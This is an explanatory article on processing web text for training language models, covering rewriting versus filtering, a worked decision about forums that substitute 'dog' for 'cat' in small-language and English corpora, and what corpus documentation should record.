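*DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of processing web text, including its own system. That system divides documents into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens. A small model then marks each chunk to be dropped, left alone or cleaned, and writes specific instructions for any rewriting. The system dropped or left alone about 35% of the chunks. The table shows average scores on 11 tests for models trained on the resulting text.

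| Training text | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 37.6 | 39.9 | 44.8 |
| Standard filtering rules | 38.8 | 40.7 | 45.4 |
| RePro, all text rewritten | 37.8 | 39.4 | 43.3 |
| ReWire, all text rewritten and expanded | 38.3 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| DataOrchestra, a separate choice for each chunk | 40.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 |

Rewriting everything worked less well than using standard rules at every model size, while choosing how to handle each chunk worked best. But just dropping the worst chunks gave the smallest model more than half of DataOrchestra's improvement with about a fifteenth of the computing. RePro and ReWire normally mix rewritten and original text, which improved their scores in a separate test.

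DataOrchestra's instructions ask the model to repair damaged text by paraphrasing it in "high-quality and clear English", which could turn slang or dialect in forum posts into standard English. The instructions for dropping chunks give no credit to very short user posts with little content.

Training on rewritten text alone can give worse results than mixing it with original text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a model turn web pages into tutorials. Models trained only on the tutorials averaged 12.3 on 12 tests, compared with 13.8 for models trained on the best ordinary web corpus and 14.3 for models trained on an equal mixture of tutorials and original web text. Other formats, such as tables and maths problems, did better than tutorials, perhaps partly because they resemble the tests. All the tests were in English.

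Models used to rewrite text also produce repetitive output. When Niklaus and colleagues asked one model for 10,000 maths problems, 7,619 outputs began with the same word, "Problem:". If a corpus contains only a few filtered forums, rewriting every page would fix a rare error but change the style of many more pages.

### Keeping the text as it is

Large models tolerate a lot of bad text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with training on five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample after many passes through it. These larger models even benefited from extra documents with all the words in random order.

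This is a strong argument against dropping text merely because it is untidy, but it applies only when training uses an enormous amount of computing. The researchers estimate that training on the full 240 trillion tokens might outperform training on a filtered version once about 10<sup>30</sup> operations are used. That is roughly 700 times the amount needed to train a trillion-parameter model once on all that text.

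They also name an exception, "non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality data", but found no large amounts of it in Common Crawl. A filter that replaces a word with another real word can produce such content.

Keeping the text is clearly right when people made the changes themselves, as with the Polish users' "p0lska" or the game players' "crop". Masks such as "\*\*\*\*" can also be worth keeping because forum readers saw them. If the model shouldn't learn to write "\*\*\*\*", the builder can exclude it from the training loss.

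### A worked decision

Suppose a group of pet forums replaces "cat" with "dog", and each document contains "dog" once. A selector picks 100,000 of their documents with a precision of .80, so 80,000 have a "dog" that the forums substituted for "cat" and 20,000 have a "dog" that somebody typed.

A repair program checks each "dog" and either changes it back or leaves it. It is wrong 5% of the time for both altered and sound documents, so it misses 4,000 altered words and damages 1,000 sound documents.

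| Choice | Documents kept | Documents with a wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| Keep unchanged | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Drop | 0 | 0 |
| Change every "dog" to "cat" | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Repair with 5% errors | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Mask the loss on "dog" | 100,000 | 80,000, but the model doesn't learn to predict the word |

Dropping the documents loses the 20,000 sound ones and another 80,000 in which only the word "dog" is wrong. Changing every "dog" to "cat" has a 20% error rate and doesn't require judging the context, so the repair program is worth using only if its error rate is lower.

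If the precision of .80 was estimated from only 20 labels, the true number of sound documents could be from about 8,000 to 42,000, so the builder should label more documents before making a choice that can't be undone.

The answer depends on the size of the corpus. The next table compares an English corpus the size of C4 with a hypothetical corpus of 400,000 documents in a small language, again assuming one use of the word per document.

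| | English, 365 million documents | Small language, 400,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus lost by dropping | 0.03% | 25% |
| Sound documents lost, as a share of the corpus | 0.005% | 5% |
| Wrong words if kept unchanged | 0.02% | 20% |
| Wrong words after repair | 0.001% | 1.25% |

In English, dropping the documents is reasonable unless the forums are the main source on some rare breed or disease. The builder can replace them with other pages about pets, and a repair program may not be worth the effort.

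In the small language, dropping the affected text removes a quarter of all the text, and there may be nothing to replace it. Keeping it unchanged is also much worse than in English, because a model could write "dog" for "cat" about one time in five when the context gives no clue to the source. Repair is clearly better than either. If no good repair program exists, masking the loss on "dog" keeps the text without training the model to repeat the error.

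The answer is different if the 80,000 documents are worthless throughout, like the pages of the Slovak content farm. They can't be repaired, so the only loss from dropping is the 20,000 sound documents. For a small language, the builder could use a narrower selector. One that selected 60,000 of the bad documents at .95 precision would lose only about 3,200 sound ones, but it would leave 20,000 bad documents in the corpus.

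Machine translations fall between these cases. In English, a builder can usually drop them. In a language like Tamil, even poor translations helped models that later trained on native text, so a builder might use labelled translations early in training and save the native text for the end.

### What the documentation should record

A corpus's documentation should list every known kind of rewriting, including any that the builder decided to keep. For the pet forums, an entry could look like this:

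```
change: "cat" -> "dog", by a word filter
where: 14 forums (list attached), crawls from 2020 to 2024
found: 100,000 documents; 160 of 200 labelled ones altered
evidence: earlier captures of 12 threads have "cat"
action: repaired by program, version 1.2
repair errors: 10 of 200 checked decisions wrong
original text: kept in the column text_as_crawled
not checked: misspellings, plurals, other languages
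```

The column with the crawled text is the most useful part, because it makes the decision reversible. Anyone who finds a better repair method, or discovers that the program changed too much, can start again from the crawled text. If storage is short, the builder can save only the changed words and their positions.

Each document should also keep its full address, crawl date and archive file. Without them, a later user can't find the raw HTML, group documents by host or add labels. Mukherjee and colleagues could run their experiment because the news corpus they used included each article's address and country.

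The documentation should distinguish the website's changes from the builder's own. It should list the builder's placeholders exactly as they appear in the text, identify every document that a language model rewrote, and give the model's name and instructions. Otherwise, the next auditor may blame a website for the builder's changes.

Builders should also explain why they dropped text and whose text it was. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of filtering in a collection of images and captions, recommends that builders justify what they count as "quality" and let outsiders examine the data. If builders drop a forum, they should therefore publish at least its address, the number of pages, their languages and main subjects, and the precision of the rule that removed them.

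Finally, the entry should state what the auditor searched for without success, for example "no black squares found in 26 million documents". A general note such as "no rewriting found" doesn't help the next auditor, because it could mean that nobody looked for replaced words.
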